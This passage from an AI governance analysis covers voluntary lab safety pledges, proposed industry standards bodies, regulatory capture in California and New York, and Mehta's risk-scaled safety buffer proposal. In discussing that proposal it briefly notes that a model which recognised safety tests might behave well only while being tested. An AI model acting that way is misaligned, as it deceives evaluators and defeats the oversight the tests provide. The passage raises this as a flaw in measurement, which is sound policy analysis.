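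Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. The agreement's main advantage is that six companies accepted independent audits without waiting for Congress. Its weakness is that companies still choose their own goals, as audited chemical firms did under the industry's Responsible Care programme. The agreement is only "morally binding", so a company that ignores its promise faces no legal penalty for that alone. California's SB 53 may provide a little enforcement, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed a safety audit could therefore violate that law.

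Some of the same companies are discussing a more permanent institution. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

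A shared body could hire specialists whom governments struggle to recruit and update its tests quickly. It would also stop companies from choosing tests that suit their own models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find.

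FINRA has some of those tools because it has legal backing. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it, so they can't leave to avoid its rules. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. If AI companies copied FINRA's funding and staffing but not its legal backing, the result would be closer to Responsible Care. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also violate antitrust law unless Congress authorised it.

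Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, which a friendly auditor may lack. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate any faults they found, and AI companies guard their secrets from one another more closely than nuclear utilities do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would instead require developers to embed outside evaluators.

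### Influence over the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Interviews can show where informed people expect capture, but not whether a particular law would have been stricter without industry influence.

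An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no such requirement, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In New York, amendments signed in March 2026 cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

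Both changes suited the industry, but there were also defensible reasons for them. Few qualified AI auditors existed in 2025, and matching California's rules spares developers from following two sets. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, dropping the audits looks more like regulatory capture than matching California's rules does, because the draft had already dealt with the shortage of auditors by delaying the audits until 2030.

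Money has also gone into elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies therefore supported different sides, though a developer can also profit from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

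Regulators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people who understand the technology. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. These moves don't imply that the report is biased, but drawing on the same group carries a risk like that of the FAA's reliance on Boeing's experts.

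A regulator strong enough to resist the companies could become dangerous. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) warns that an agency could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, force them to build backdoors or punish those out of political favour. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how the agency uses the data, judicial review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Such limits would matter for California's proposed shutdown power. For example, a court could review an emergency order within days without delaying the shutdown.

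Protecting against abuse can make verification harder, though. Mehta wants the regulator to check companies' claims independently, but wants companies to leave their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, out of their reports. Evaluators could meet both aims by running tests on the company's premises, much as METR's staff work inside Anthropic.

### Safety buffers that tighten with risk

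Mehta's main proposal, published in July 2026, borrows from the capital rules for banks. A riskier model would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits. The proposal starts with models that companies use internally, which most current rules barely cover. Three measures would determine the size of this "buffer" of safeguards.

The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

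compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations that has an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4 would score 2 × 10²⁵. A company that understated the model's reach as 0.2 would halve the score, as a bank lowers its capital requirement by reporting less risk.

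The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted for the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, full access counts as 1 and ordinary use through a public interface as 0.2. If a company's own testers are weighted 0.5 for independence, 100 hours of their work with full access counts as 50, while 100 hours by fully independent outsiders with ordinary access counts as 20. Giving the outsiders full access would raise their total to 100, so a company scores higher when it opens its models to independent testers.

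The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. It is the easiest to game, because a company could train the model on similar tests, and a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them.

Mehta expects companies to game the rules and adapts the output floor used for banks to limit this. Evaluators would also score each model using standard tables, and companies would publish both results so that any large gap was visible. Outside auditors could check the figures and trigger penalties for false ones.

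The formula's relative scales cause drift that these checks would not catch. If the most widely used system doubled its reach, the reach value of the model in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and its score would halve, although it could do as much damage as before. The most autonomous system always scores 1 for autonomy, however autonomous it becomes. Mehta's rule also tightens every buffer when the industry's total score rises quickly, but that total might not rise quickly even if autonomy surged across the industry. Two further inputs, danger thresholds declared in advance and results on standard tests, might reveal such a surge, but fixed scales would be a simpler solution.

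Buffers would also relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government. But a pause in progress doesn't make existing models less dangerous, so only the extra requirement added during a surge should fall.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that continually prices a developer's risk and no central bank to step in after a failure. AI abilities can also change in weeks, while credit cycles take years. The numbers might therefore give false assurance, and Mehta proposes calibrating them in a voluntary pilot. The two US agencies suggested as hosts have no power to compel reports or enforce the rules, so for now a developer could decline to take part.
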